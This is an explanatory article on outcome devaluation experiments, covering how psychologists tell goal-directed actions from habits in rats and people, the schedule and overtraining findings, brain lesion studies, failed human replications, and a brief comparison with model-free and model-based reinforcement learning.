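# Outcome Devaluation Experiments and How Reward Changes Reach Behavior

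## What is an outcome devaluation experiment?

An outcome devaluation experiment is a psychology method for finding out why an animal performs a learned action. In the usual version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive while the lever is unavailable, and later returns the lever and counts the presses. If the rat had been pressing because it wanted the food, it should now press less. If the sight of the lever simply triggers the press, the rat should keep pressing at its old rate, even though it would refuse to eat the food.

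Psychologists call the food in such an experiment the outcome, and lowering its worth outcome devaluation. An action is goal-directed if it depends on knowing what it leads to and on how much the animal wants that result now. A habit is a learned response that the situation triggers, and it continues even when its outcome has lost its worth. People have both, and Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of switching on a light. A person may do it for a goal, because the page they are reading has become too dim, or out of habit, on walking into any dark room, and keep doing it after the switch has broken. Someone who saw them reach for the switch once could not tell whether the action was goal-directed or a habit.

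### Two explanations of a lever press

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike offered the first general theory of this kind of learning in 1898. He shut cats in boxes with food in view outside, and rigged each box so that an act such as pulling a string or pressing a lever opened the door. The cats clawed, bit and tried to squeeze out until they did the right thing by accident. Over repeated trials they got out faster, but Thorndike saw no sign that they understood why the door opened. He concluded that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal did in it, a principle he named the Law of Effect.

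On this stimulus–response account, food strengthens the response during training and has no further role. The animal learns to perform the act in that box, without learning what the act is for. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, shows why this is odd with the example of a child lifting the lid of a cookie jar. If the stimulus–response account were the whole truth, the child could only answer "I dunno" when asked why.

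Edward Tolman thought that absurd, and argued in 1932 that animals act on what they expect their actions to bring. In his account, the rat presses because it knows that pressing produces food and it wants the food. The two camps argued for decades, but as Nelson observes, they had no behavioural technique that could distinguish between their positions.

Ordinary training cannot distinguish Thorndike's account of lever pressing from Tolman's, as the philosopher Stephen Butterfill explains in the lecture slides *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*. Both accounts predict that a rat given food for pressing a lever will press more often. On Thorndike's account, this is because each pellet strengthens the link between the chamber and the press. On Tolman's, it is because the rat has learned that pressing brings food, and it likes food. Further training doesn't help, because the two accounts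 still make the same prediction. To get different predictions, the experimenter needs a situation in which the food's value to the rat now differs from its value during training.

An experiment in Tolman's laboratory came close to showing that rats act on an expectation of reward. Rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash, which they liked, and on the tenth run found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the eleventh run they slowed down, and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever found seeds. That looks like disappointment, which requires an expectation, but there is another possible explanation, which Blaisdell describes for other maze studies of the period. Because the rats found the seeds at the end of their own run, the new outcome may have directly changed the link between situation and response, as Thorndike proposed. Ruling this out requires changing the food's value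 without ever letting the food follow the action after the change.

### The procedure, step by step

The experiment begins with training, in which a hungry rat in a small chamber learns that pressing a lever delivers food. Overtraining (continuing practice long after the rat has learned the action) can produce a habit.

The rat then learns that the food is bad, during sessions in which it cannot press. The most common method is to inject the rat with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. A rat that feels sick soon after eating a food comes to reject it. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* gave rats 40 free deliveries of the food a day for three days. Immediately after each session, one group was injected with lithium chloride and the other with harmless salt water.

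The experiment is convincing because the illness is kept separate from the action. If the rats had pressed, eaten and then felt ill, Thorndike could have explained any later drop in pressing, since his law also covers actions that turn out badly. Some experimenters also move the rats to another place so that they do not connect the illness with the training chamber. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, the first round of pairings took place in a separate feeding room and the next four in the training chamber with the levers withdrawn. Each rat became ill after one food and received a harmless injection after another. The experimenters varied which food was paired with illness across rats, so that a general preference for pellets or sugar could not produce the result.

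The other common method is to let the animal eat until it has had enough. The rats in *Diet-induced deficits in goal-directed control* had an hour of free access either to the food they had earned by pressing or to a different food, and then went into the chamber for a five-minute test. A rat may press less just because it is full, so the experiment needs the group that ate the different food. Both groups have just eaten freely, so a difference in pressing between them has to do with the particular food that was earned. Satiety also wears off, which allowed the experimenters to test the same rats again with the two foods swapped. Lithium chloride produces a more lasting dislike, though it usually takes several sessions to establish.

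The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer produces food. Psychologists call this an extinction test, because an action that no longer produces a reward gradually dies out. The food is withheld because a rat that received a pellet it now finds disgusting would learn directly that pressing has an unpleasant result, and its pressing would fall under either account. Without pellets, the rat can rely only on what it learned about pressing during training and what it has since learned about the food. If it presses less than a comparison rat, it must have combined the two.

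Both groups press less as the test goes on because neither is earning anything, so the evidence is the difference between them, especially in the early minutes. This is one reason the tests are short. According to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, researchers consider the action goal-directed if the rats whose food was paired with illness press less than the rats that had the food and the illness separately, and a habit if they press just as much.

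If rats press just as much after devaluation, they may never have come to dislike the food. Experimenters therefore check whether the animals still eat it, or reconnect the lever after the extinction test and see what happens when pressing delivers the food again. In an experiment reported in 1980, Christopher Adams trained rats for five days, paired their sucrose pellets with illness, and found no reduction in pressing during extinction. When pressing delivered the pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others. They had therefore learned to dislike the pellets, but this had not reduced their pressing during extinction. Nelson takes this as a sign that the pressing was already habitual. Blaisdell attributes such early failures to the rats not having tasted the food again after learning to dislike it.

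### Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment

The following year Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first report of a successful devaluation effect, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then paired lithium chloride with the food the rats had worked for in some rats, and with the other food in the rest.

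| Group | Food that pressing earned | Free food | Pressing in the extinction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to the earned food | followed by illness | safe | lower |
| Aversion to the free food | safe | followed by illness | higher |

The free food controls for the general effects of illness. If the experiment had simply compared sick rats with healthy ones, the sick rats might have pressed less because lithium chloride had left them weak, nervous of the experimenters' routine, or off food in general. None of these explanations requires a rat to know what a lever is for. In the 1981 design, every rat had been ill and had learned to dislike one of two familiar foods, so any general effect of nausea on energy or appetite applied to both groups. Both groups had also received the same reward for pressing, so a pure stimulus–response account gives no reason for them to press at different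 rates. The groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one that pressing had produced.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Blaisdell notes that the difference appeared as soon as they returned to the lever, so they did not need new experience to learn that pressing had become pointless. They must have remembered which food the lever delivered and used that information once they disliked the food. Dickinson later concluded that "the laboratory rat fits the teleological model", meaning that the rat acts for the sake of a goal.

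That conclusion fits the difference between the groups better than it fits all of the rats' behaviour. The mean pressing rates that Dickinson plotted in a 1985 chapter show that the rats pressed less for the devalued food but did not stop. A rat acting only on its wants would have no reason to press for food that disgusts it. In 2016, Dickinson wrote that he and Adams had noticed the remaining presses at the time and suspected they were habitual. Butterfill sensibly concludes in the notes to *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* that goal-directed and habitual processes can drive the same action at the same time, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two an action "is". Devaluation removes the goal-directed process's contribution to pressing, so the presses that remain give a rough idea of how much the habit contributes.

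In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla strengthened the case for goal-directed action by comparing two actions within each animal. Each rat had a lever to press and a chain to pull. One of them produced pellets, and the other produced sugar solution. After the researchers paired one of these rewards with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it and kept up the other. It is hard to see how weakness or a dislike of the chamber could reduce one action but not the other. Balleine and Dickinson found the same pattern in 1998 using satiety, with one lever earning a salty drink and another a lemon-flavoured one. After drinking one flavour for an hour, rats pressed that flavour's lever less.

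Even so, a lever and a chain are different objects, and a rat sees each of them shortly before a particular food arrives. The rat might connect the sight of the lever with pellets, and find the lever less inviting once pellets have made the rat sick, without knowing anything about the effect of pressing. Blaisdell's definition of goal-directed behaviour requires the behaviour to depend both on the outcome's worth and on the fact that the action brings the outcome about. Experimenters test the second condition separately, for instance by delivering food only when the rat refrains from pressing. A rat that keeps pressing under that rule is not guided by what its pressing does.

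### The same distinction in reinforcement learning

Computer scientists arrived at a similar distinction while designing machines that learn from reward. Their field, reinforcement learning, studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, where reward is a number. Its terms let us describe more precisely what changes when a food loses its value.

A person turns left at a certain corner every morning to buy coffee from a kiosk. The person's brain converts the taste and warmth of the coffee into a reward signal, which represents how good the coffee was. The reward function is the rule that converts what happens to an agent into a reward signal. After many mornings, the person has also stored an estimate of how good it is to turn left at that corner. This estimate is a learned value, and the part of an agent that stores such estimates is its value function,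 or critic. The policy is the mapping from situations to actions, such as from being at this corner to turning left.

The person could come to make that left turn in two broad ways. In model-free learning, each good cup raises the stored value of turning left, or directly strengthens the tendency to turn left, and the learner doesn't store what the turn leads to. Choosing is quick because the person only has to look up which direction has the higher value. In model-based planning, the person uses knowledge of how the world works, such as that the left turn leads to a kiosk selling a certain coffee. They then judge how good that coffee would be today. Planning takes more effort, but it uses information that the stored value leaves out.

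Now suppose the person drinks the same coffee at home on Sunday, becomes violently ill, and can no longer stand the thought of it. On Monday, a planner reaches the corner, foresees the coffee, feels queasy and walks straight on. A purely model-free learner turns left because its estimate comes from mornings when the coffee was good, and nothing on Sunday involved the corner. The estimate will fall only after the person has gone to the kiosk and had a bad cup, possibly several. Sunday's illness corresponds to the lithium chloride, and Monday's walk corresponds to the extinction test until the coffee arrives. Goal-directed rats behave like the planner, and rats with a habit behave like the model-free learner.

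The example also shows that "the reward changed" can describe several different events. The illness changed how much reward one drink yields under the person's existing reward function, while the designers of an artificial agent can rewrite the function itself, which is a more drastic intervention. Either way, the agent still has a policy, and perhaps stored values and a model of the world, that it built under the old conditions. A planner that has registered the change can act on it at its next decision, but a stored value may stay wrong until further experience corrects it. This raises the question of which parts of an agent change when the reward does, and when they change.

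## When do animals keep working for an outcome they no longer want?

Animals often keep working for an outcome they no longer want if they have practised the action for a long time. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after he paired the food with illness, but rats trained with 500 did not. The usual interpretation is that pressing had become a habit for the rats with more training.

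But besides having more practice, a rat with 500 rewarded presses has eaten five times as many rewards as one with 100, and it has usually settled into a steady pace. Adams suspected that the eating mattered. He suggested that a rat at first remembers what the food is like, but after hundreds of rewards remembers only that pressing brings something good. The illness teaches the rat to dislike a particular taste, so a rat that no longer expects that taste has no reason to stop. It would still be pressing for food, but a devaluation test would count its pressing as a habit.

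Anthony Dickinson, who had worked with Adams on the 1981 experiment, thought the steady pace mattered more. His reasons came from experiments on how the reward depends on the rat's effort.

### Paying by the press or by the clock

Experimenters rarely reward every press. Instead, a rule called a schedule of reinforcement determines which presses earn food. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. For example, each press might have a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, food depends mainly on time. A pellet becomes available after a delay that might average 60 seconds, and the next press collects it, so pressing twice as often doesn't earn twice as many pellets.

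Suppose a rat presses *b* times a minute at irregular moments. On the ratio schedule it earns *b*/20 pellets a minute. On the interval schedule it waits an average of one minute for a pellet to become available and another 1/*b* minutes until its next press, so it earns 1/(1 + 1/*b*) pellets a minute.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per hour on the ratio schedule | Pellets per hour on the interval schedule |
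|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 55 |
| 20 | 60 | 57 |
| 40 | 120 | 59 |

A rat that speeds up from 10 to 40 presses a minute earns four times as many pellets on the ratio schedule, but only about four more pellets an hour on the interval schedule.

In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams trained rats to press for food on either a ratio or an interval schedule, then paired the food with illness. In the extinction test, the ratio-trained rats pressed less, while the interval-trained rats kept pressing. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, which reviews this work, notes that interval schedules tend to produce habits more readily even when experimenters match the amount of training or the chance that a press earns food.

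According to Dickinson's rate-correlation account, a rat learns that pressing brings food by getting more food when it presses more. As long as pressing and food rise and fall together, this knowledge stays strong and guides the rat's behavior. When they stop varying together, the knowledge loses its influence, and the rat presses because it has come to associate the chamber with pressing.

The account also explains Adams's result. A newly trained rat presses in bursts separated by pauses, and its food arrives in the same pattern. After several hundred rewards, it presses at a steady rate, so it gets no evidence of how changing that rate would affect the food, even on a ratio schedule, where the effect would be large. Overtraining and interval schedules would then produce habits for the same reason.

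Bouton points out that Dickinson's influential account has had surprisingly few direct tests. Reed tested it with people in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*. Students played an investment game with two fictitious countries, in which each key press cost one unit of a country's currency and occasionally returned 40. Reed later told them that one currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value. On ratio schedules, players then invested less in that country. On interval schedules the effect was weak, except where the intervals were short. In the last two experiments, devaluation made a difference only if the returns depended strongly on the rate of pressing and the players had varied their own rate enough to experience this. Dickinson's account predicts this result, though reading that imaginary money has lost its value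 is rather different from a rat's experience of being sick.

Reed also separated the presses that began a burst from those that came within a second of the previous press. News of the collapse mainly reduced the presses inside bursts. Reed takes this to mean that starting a burst is a habit and continuing it is goal-directed, and that ratio schedules look more goal-directed overall because they produce longer bursts. If so, a player's total on either schedule combines habitual and goal-directed presses, much like the pressing of the 1981 rats that slowed down without stopping.

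### Trouble for the schedule account

In 2020 Garr and colleagues trained rats on interval schedules that made food available every 15 or 45 seconds on average. After a moderate amount of training, only the rats on the 15-second schedule were sensitive to devaluation. With prolonged training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became sensitive too. More training had made their pressing goal-directed, the opposite of what Adams had found.

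Garr and colleagues proposed that rats on a sparse schedule take longer to learn what pressing does, because food rarely follows soon after a press. A rat that ignores devaluation may therefore have learned what the lever does and later formed a habit, or it may not have learned what the lever does yet. The extinction test gives the same result in both cases, so a single test after a single amount of training can't show that an action has changed from goal-directed to habitual.

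Ratio schedules don't guarantee goal-directed action either. In one experiment from *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats pressed a lever that was always available and earned sugar solution for every fifth press. They were still sensitive to devaluation after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. Other rats quickly formed a habit when their lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial and withdrew once they had earned the reward. Rats working for pellets gave less consistent results. Both arrangements required five presses for the same sugar solution, so the difference must have had something to do with the way the lever appeared.

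The best-known evidence that overtraining alone is not enough to cause habit comes from Colwill and Rescorla. In their 1985 and 1988 experiments, rats that could choose between actions for different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Dickinson's account can explain this result, because a rat with two actions available keeps switching between them, so its rate of pressing each lever keeps changing and the amount of food from that lever changes with it.

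Alternatively, having two foods might help the rat remember which is which, preventing the fading of detail that Adams suspected. Peter Holland found support for this in 2004, when rats trained on two actions for the *same* food lost their sensitivity to devaluation after long training. Kosaki and Dickinson then gave all their rats two foods. One group earned each food on its own lever. The other group pressed a single lever for one food and received the second food free, as in the 1981 experiment. After extensive training on an interval schedule, only the rats with two levers were sensitive to devaluation. Experience of two foods was therefore not enough to prevent a habit. Having a different action for each food also seems to matter.

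A rat's lever pressing can stay goal-directed even when the rat isn't choosing between levers. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* presented two levers in turn, for five minutes at a time, with a different food for each. One group could earn food every 15 seconds on average and the other, for most of its training, every 90 seconds. After 15 sessions, the rats on the sparse schedule were still sensitive to devaluation, while those on the rich schedule had formed a habit. But the rats on the rich schedule had also earned about 1,400 rewards, compared with about 470 for the other group, so the researchers ran a second experiment that reversed these totals by changing the length of the turns.

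| Schedule | About 470 rewards in total | About 1,400 rewards in total |
|---|---|---|
| Food every 15 seconds on average | pressed less after devaluation | kept pressing |
| Food every 90 seconds on average | pressed less after devaluation | pressed less after devaluation |

A habit appeared only when the rate of reward was high and the total number of rewards was large. This evidence is tentative, because the comparison spans two separate experiments with 12 rats in each group, and the turns at the levers differed greatly in length. Still, it counts somewhat against a simple rule that sparse interval schedules produce habits. The researchers had predicted the opposite result, based on findings by Garr and colleagues. They now suggest that frequent rewards speed up both kinds of learning, so an action would become both goal-directed and habitual sooner, and the result would depend on when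 the animals were tested.

Training with two levers and two foods does not always prevent habit either. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, trained mice with both and found that an action the mice had practised extensively no longer adjusted when its reward lost value. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats could choose between two levers, but signals indicated which one would produce food pellets. The rats learned to press the correct lever for each signal, and their pressing did not adjust when the researchers later paired the pellets with illness.

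### When the reward is certain

Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont clarified the role of signals with experiments designed to be more like everyday life. Human habits usually have a trigger, such as walking into a dark room, whereas a rat in a standard experiment has the same lever in front of it for half an hour or more. In *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018) therefore used a 30-second tone as a trigger. Pressing the lever earned pellets only while the tone was playing, on an interval schedule that also averaged 30 seconds. The rats learned to press 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and no more than 10 times a minute between tones.

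Rats pressed less after devaluation whether they had trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions, although the researchers had expected them to form a habit. The rats trained for 66 sessions made about 1,054 rewarded presses. Bouton reports that about 360 were enough to form a habit in the laboratory's experiments without a tone.

A habit did form when the researchers lengthened the tone to eight minutes. But the longer tone also made the reward more certain, because every eight-minute tone brought some food, while about half of the 30-second tones ended before the rat earned any. So the researchers went back to the 30-second tone and varied only the certainty. One group could earn at least one pellet in every tone and another could do so in only half of the tones, but both groups had the same total number of rewarded presses. After devaluation, the rats with a reward in every tone kept pressing, while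 the rats with an uncertain reward pressed less. The laboratory later found the same difference with a six-second tone and a much richer schedule.

This is hard to explain with the rate-correlation account. Both groups earned food by pressing during the tone, and between tones they hardly pressed and earned none. Effort and reward rose and fell together throughout every session, so on Dickinson's view both groups should have remained goal-directed.

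Thrailkill and colleagues suggest that the rats stop paying attention to their own behaviour once its reward is predictable. The idea comes from research showing that rats keep turning towards a light that food follows only half the time, but turn less towards one that food always follows, presumably because there is nothing more to learn about it. The lever experiments measured pressing, not attention, so extending the idea from lights to the rats' own actions is an inference. When the signal was the arrival of the lever itself, however, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was certain. Bouton suspects that a lever sliding out of the wall is so noticeable that occasional missed rewards do little to weaken its effect, but says his group doesn't fully understand the difference.

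None of the three accounts explains all the results. Repetition seems to be needed for most habits, but Thrailkill's rats show that even a lot of it may not be enough. The rate-correlation account explains the difference between ratio and interval schedules and the effect of having two levers, but does not easily explain the results with the tones. The predictability account explains those results, and perhaps why the rats with the sliding lever formed habits so fast, but it was not designed to explain why ratio and interval schedules differ. All three address how a habit begins, but not what happens to the animal's earlier knowledge of what the action was for.

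### Does a habit erase the animal's knowledge of the outcome?

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have lost the knowledge that pressing brings that food, or it may still have the knowledge while habit controls its behavior. If it still knows, it could adjust as soon as the habit weakened; otherwise, it would have to relearn what the lever does. According to Bouton, a quantitative model that Perez and Dickinson published in 2020 assumes that habit learning erases the earlier knowledge.

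Researchers can disable the part of the brain that supports a habit and see whether goal-directed behaviour remains. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, studied the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is important for learning and selecting actions. They damaged its upper outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, in some rats, then trained all the rats to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules that normally produce habits. After the researchers paired the sugar with illness, rats with and without the damage reduced their sugar consumption by a similar amount. In the extinction test, the undamaged rats kept pressing the lever, while the rats with dorsolateral damage reduced their pressing.

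A second experiment added rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum. They didn't significantly reduce their pressing after devaluation, so striatal damage in general can't account for the first result. Yin and colleagues concluded that the dorsolateral striatum is necessary for forming habits, and that control returns to the goal-directed system when the habit system is disabled. But the damage came before the training, so the rats with dorsolateral damage may never have formed a habit. If they didn't, the experiment can't show what happens to the knowledge in a rat that does form one.

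Researchers at Cardiff University found a similar pattern in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In one group of rats they damaged the infralimbic cortex, and in another the prelimbic cortex, an adjoining region on the same inner surface. A third group had surgery that left both regions intact. Each rat then learned to press one lever in one chamber, where it earned about 500 rewards, and a different lever in another chamber, where it earned 50 rewards of a different food. Before the extinction tests, the rats had free access to one of the two foods for an hour.

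| Group | Number of rats | Action with 50 rewards | Action with 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 10 | sensitive to devaluation | not sensitive |
| Infralimbic damage | 7 | sensitive | sensitive |
| Prelimbic damage | 10 | not sensitive | not sensitive |

The undamaged rats reproduced Adams's overtraining effect within single animals. A rat could have a habit in one chamber and a goal-directed action in the other on the same day. Infralimbic damage kept even the much-practised action goal-directed, while prelimbic damage made even the new action insensitive to devaluation. All three groups learned to press at the same rate, and every group turned down the food it had just filled up on, so prelimbic damage did not stop the rats from learning to press or spoil their judgement of the food.

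The researchers also counted how often the rats went to the tray where the food arrived. Eating a food beforehand reduced these visits in all groups and both chambers, so an undamaged rat with a habit pressed the lever as before but went to collect the food less often. On the much-practised lever, undamaged rats pressed less than rats with infralimbic damage even after filling up on the *other* food. Habits do not adjust to the value of the particular food they earn, but the researchers think a full stomach weakens habits in general, whatever the rat has eaten.

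As in the striatum experiments, the damage came before training. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross avoided this problem by letting rats with an intact infralimbic cortex practise long enough to form a habit, then silencing the region with a drug only for the test. Those rats pressed less for the devalued food, while rats with a working infralimbic cortex did not. The rats can't have learned anything about the lever from the drug, so they must have known all along that pressing earned that food. The infralimbic cortex had been helping to keep that knowledge from affecting what they did.

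The prelimbic cortex seems to matter for goal-directed action mainly while a rat is learning what its action produces, and much less once the rat has learned it. In *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) temporarily silenced the region to separate learning an action from performing it later, and they describe the region's role as transient.

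Later work by Bouton's group suggests that the infralimbic cortex matters for well-practised behaviour even when that behaviour is not a habit. Shipman and colleagues trained rats extensively on one action and moderately on another, then silenced either the infralimbic or the prelimbic cortex during the test. Silencing the infralimbic cortex reduced the extensively trained action, and silencing the prelimbic cortex reduced the moderately trained one. But devaluation reduced both actions, so both were goal-directed rather than habitual.

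A Vermont dissertation, *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, reports an experiment in which rats learned a single action that was goal-directed in one chamber and habitual in another. Silencing the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit, which could not happen if the region only suppressed goal-directed behaviour. The dissertation instead describes the infralimbic cortex as involved in switching between the two kinds of control, in either direction. Coutureau and Killcross's main finding still holds, because an animal can switch back to goal-directed control only if it has kept the knowledge.

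### How a habit becomes goal-directed again

In Shipman's results, an extensively trained action responded to devaluation when it should have been a habit. Trask and colleagues traced this to the training for a second action, which took place in another chamber on days mixed in with the last training sessions for the first. Without those extra sessions, the first action was a habit. Free pellets in the second chamber at that point in training, with no second action to learn, were enough to make the well-practised action goal-directed again.

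Bouton and colleagues found evidence that unexpected food could do this in a single session. They gave rats long training with either grain or sugar pellets, then switched half of them to the other pellet for one session. Afterwards, the researchers paired the original pellet with illness. Rats without the surprise session kept pressing, as expected after so much practice, while rats that had it pressed less. Learning that pressing could bring a new food is not by itself a reason to press less once the old one has become disgusting, so these rats must still have connected the lever with the original pellet.

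In another of these experiments, the surprise came after the rats had formed the habit and learned to dislike the food. Just before the test, some rats spent 30 minutes in their home cages eating pellets unrelated to the lever. Among these rats, those whose usual food had been paired with illness pressed less than those whose food had not. Rats that didn't get the unexpected meal still pressed out of habit. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference among the rats that got the meal, because they had all just eaten the same pellets. Like the drug in Coutureau and Killcross's experiment, the meal gave the rats no new information about the lever or the food it used to deliver.

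A change of place has a similar effect. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little lever training in one chamber, which made the action goal-directed, and then much more in a second chamber with a different smell, look and feel, which made it a habit. They then paired the food with illness in both chambers, so that the rats would not learn to avoid it in only one. This reduced lever pressing in the first chamber but not in the second. In another experiment, the action was also goal-directed when rats were tested in a third chamber, where they had never pressed a lever.

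The third chamber is more informative because the rat has never pressed the lever there, whereas a rat that returns to the first chamber might be recalling what it learned there. Knowledge of what the lever does evidently carries over to a new place better than the habit does. Steinfeld and Bouton found this even after letting the rats press without reward in one chamber until they had almost stopped. When the rats moved to another chamber, they started pressing again, out of habit if they had formed the habit there and as a goal-directed action if the chamber was new.

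Bouton explains these findings by comparing habit learning with extinction. An extinguished action often comes back in a new place, which shows that the animal learned to withhold it where it was extinguished rather than forgetting it. Bouton proposes that long practice similarly adds a link between situation and response that suppresses the older knowledge without removing it. The link depends on the surroundings in which it formed, so the older knowledge regains control when those surroundings change. Surprising food may have the same effect because it makes a familiar chamber seem different, or because it makes the animal attend again to what it is doing. As an example, Bouton describes planning to go to the grocery store one Sunday but driving to the laboratory instead. On noticing the mistake, Bouton drove to the store.

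The model in which habits erase earlier knowledge would need considerable changes to explain these findings. However, the recoveries come from rats that had made a few hundred rewarded presses in unchanging chambers, and much longer practice might make a habit harder to dislodge. Bouton raises that possibility for drug addiction, where the switch between habit and goal-directed action may become "sticky". Even then, an addicted person would still know what the drug does and whether they want it, but would find it harder to act on that knowledge where they usually take it.

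## Do people form habits that ignore a changed outcome?

Psychologists have found it hard to reproduce the rats' overtraining effect in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the first success in 2009, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. They recruited 32 young adults who liked chocolate and corn chips, and asked them to fast for at least six hours. The participants then lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and Fritos, which they ate afterwards. An abstract picture on the screen signalled which snack was available, and a diagram showed which button to press. Snacks came on an interval schedule, with one becoming available every 10 seconds on average.

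Half of the participants did two eight-minute sessions in one day. The other half did four sessions a day for three days, six times as much practice. Each person then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. The three-day group still pressed for it about as much as for the other snack. The two groups had pressed at similar rates before devaluation and reported a similar drop in liking for the snack afterwards, so the difference seemed to come from the extra practice.

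The scans were consistent with this result. Over the three days, part of the putamen responded more and more strongly to the pictures. The putamen is roughly the human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need to form habits. But the extinction test was too short to give usable scans, so the study could not show that this region kept people pressing.

### Five failed attempts

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits in people through extra practice (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018).

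| Task | People | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Tricomi's snack task, in New York | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
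| Tricomi's snack task, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

In the first task, a white shape on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and pressing the matching pedal prevented it. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants it was safe. Participants made 74% fewer presses for the safe wrist and kept protecting the other. Those with more practice adjusted about as well as those with less. But the task had weaknesses, since two trials may not be enough to learn it properly and participants could ignore one side of the screen during the test.

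The second experiment dealt with both problems by giving the least-practised group four trials and showing all the warning pictures in the centre. The outcome was now an unpleasant noise in one ear, which the researchers devalued by removing an earpiece. Presses for the safe ear fell by 79%. People with 48 trials may have adjusted less well than people with four, but those with 96 adjusted as well as those with four, so adjustment did not steadily worsen with practice.

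The third experiment used the slips-of-action task, which rushes people so that they make mistakes. Participants learned which of two keys won a coin for each of four symbols, practising two of the symbols for three days and the other two for one. The researchers then told them that a stock market crash had made some coins subtract points instead of adding them. Each symbol appeared for one second, and participants had to avoid pressing a key if it signalled a coin that now lost points. They made no more mistakes with the symbols they had practised for three days than with those they had practised for one.

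For the last two experiments, the researchers repeated the snack task with advice from Tricomi. Based on the size of the 2009 effect, 16 people in total should have been enough to detect it. They did not find the effect among 64 people in New York or 51 in Amsterdam. In each city, both the one-day and three-day groups pressed less for the snack they had filled up on.

One small difference in procedure might matter. Participants in all three snack studies heard at the start that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a food. The replications repeated this every morning, whereas Tricomi's team said it only on the first day. The daily reminder could have kept the replications' three-day groups thinking about what they wanted. Giving the instruction only once also raises a doubt about the original result. Tricomi's one-day group heard it on the day of the test and the three-day group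 heard it two days earlier, so the groups may have differed in how well they remembered that they could stop. De Wit's team suspects that such details are minor.

### A larger replication and a dispute about what it means

All three researchers from the 2009 study then joined a much larger attempt to repeat it, which Pool, Gera and colleagues describe in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. Four laboratories, in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv, ran five studies and registered their main analysis in advance. They tested 327 people and analysed the results of 306. Extra training made no significant difference in any of the studies. When the team combined their data with the earlier snack experiments, devaluation had an effect of 0.54 standard deviations after one day of training and 0.41 after three. Habit theory predicts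 a smaller effect after more training, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

The averages did not show that participants fell into two groups. A statistical analysis identified 94 people who clearly pressed less for the devalued snack and 212 who changed little or not at all. The second group made up about 68% of those with one day of training and 71% of those with three. Pool and colleagues therefore suggest that the task creates habits too quickly for further training to have much effect, since most people may already have a habit after 16 minutes of practice.

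They also used questionnaires from 199 participants to check whether stress affected the results. People who reported little anxiety, worry or discontent did show the overtraining effect, while those who reported a lot were already insensitive to devaluation after one day. This could explain the 2009 result, since people who volunteer for brain scans tend to be less anxious than those who volunteer for other experiments. However, the team had not planned this analysis and presented the finding as exploratory.

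The effect of extra training has not replicated well since. Gera and colleagues repeated the snack task in a scanner and again found no effect of extra training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested 107 students and found neither an overtraining effect nor any link with stress.

Vázquez-Millán's team has a simpler explanation, that many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the snack. Participants who are full of M&Ms know they don't have to eat the ones they earn. They may keep pressing because they want some for later, think the goal is a high score, or are bored. Some may also have stopped eating before they were full. The team therefore replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Most participants then adjusted their pressing, whether they had trained for one day or three.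 Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the devaluation.

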